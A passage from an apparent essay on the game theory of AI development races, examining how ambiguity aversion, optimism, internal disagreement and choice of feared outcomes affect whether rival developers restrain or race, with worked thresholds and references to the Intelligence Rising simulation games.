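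Agreements between governments face the same problems with less access. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising gives some idea of what would happen without them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played governments and technology companies. Even when players had agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and players regularly stole each other's models or algorithms.

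These are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, and players may deceive more freely when nothing real is at stake. The pattern still suggests that a signed agreement alone would leave δ high.

### Whose pessimism, and about what

All the thresholds so far assume pure pessimists, but people who found AI companies may well be optimists. Schipper showed that competition can favour optimism when actions are substitutes. In *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2009), players choose their attitude to uncertainty before they play, and in some games optimism is the only equilibrium choice.

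Moderate optimism weakens the results without reversing them. A developer that expects restraint puts a weight of δ(1 − α) on the rival racing, so with α = 0.5 the threshold for δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in both races. If optimism is strong enough that δα is above 0.75, the results reverse, and both developers hold back in the stag hunt and race in chicken, whatever each expects the other to do. Verification would then prevent a disaster in chicken, whereas it did harm there among pessimists.

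A developer could also be optimistic about its technology and pessimistic about its rival, which is the worst combination for restraint. If it assumes a 2% risk, the lowest in the earlier range, racing is dominant, so reassurance about the rival would not change its choice.

Companies and governments are not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party also plays a game for re-election, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government work with different models of uncertainty.

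Disagreement among its members can make an organisation behave as if it were averse to ambiguity even when none of them is. In the stag hunt, restraint is worthwhile if the rival will hold back with probability at least 0.75. Suppose three advisers put this probability at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.77, and two of the three favour restraint. But if each adviser can veto restraint, the organisation races, as a maxmin player with these three priors would. If each could instead veto racing, the organisation would hold back. The decision rule can therefore matter as much as anyone's attitude to uncertainty.

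A more basic objection is that the modeller chooses what the worst case is. Keep R = 3 and T = 2, and let a developer fear a racing rival in one of three ways:

- It fears domination if it holds back alone (S = −9, P = 0). It then restrains only if δ is at most 0.1.
- It fears an accident if both race (S = −3, P = −9). Restraint is then best at every δ.
- It fears that any racing rival will ruin everyone, whatever it does itself (S = P). Ambiguity then has no effect on its choice.

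The result depends largely on which of these fears the analyst picks. But that choice is at least explicit, and interviews or internal documents could show which fear dominates. The effect of a feared outcome, however terrible it sounds, depends on how much worse it would be for a developer that held back than for one that raced.

Nobody has measured the δ of an AI developer, and the thresholds only show how large it would have to be. For a pure pessimist whose best estimate is certain restraint, a δ of 0.25 means that she cannot rule out a 25% chance that the rival will race. Researchers could ask decision-makers for that upper limit as well as their best estimate. Choices alone would not be enough to measure δ, because someone who believed the chance was 25% would behave the same way. A better test would give decision-makers stronger evidence for an estimate they already hold and see whether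 they change their plans.
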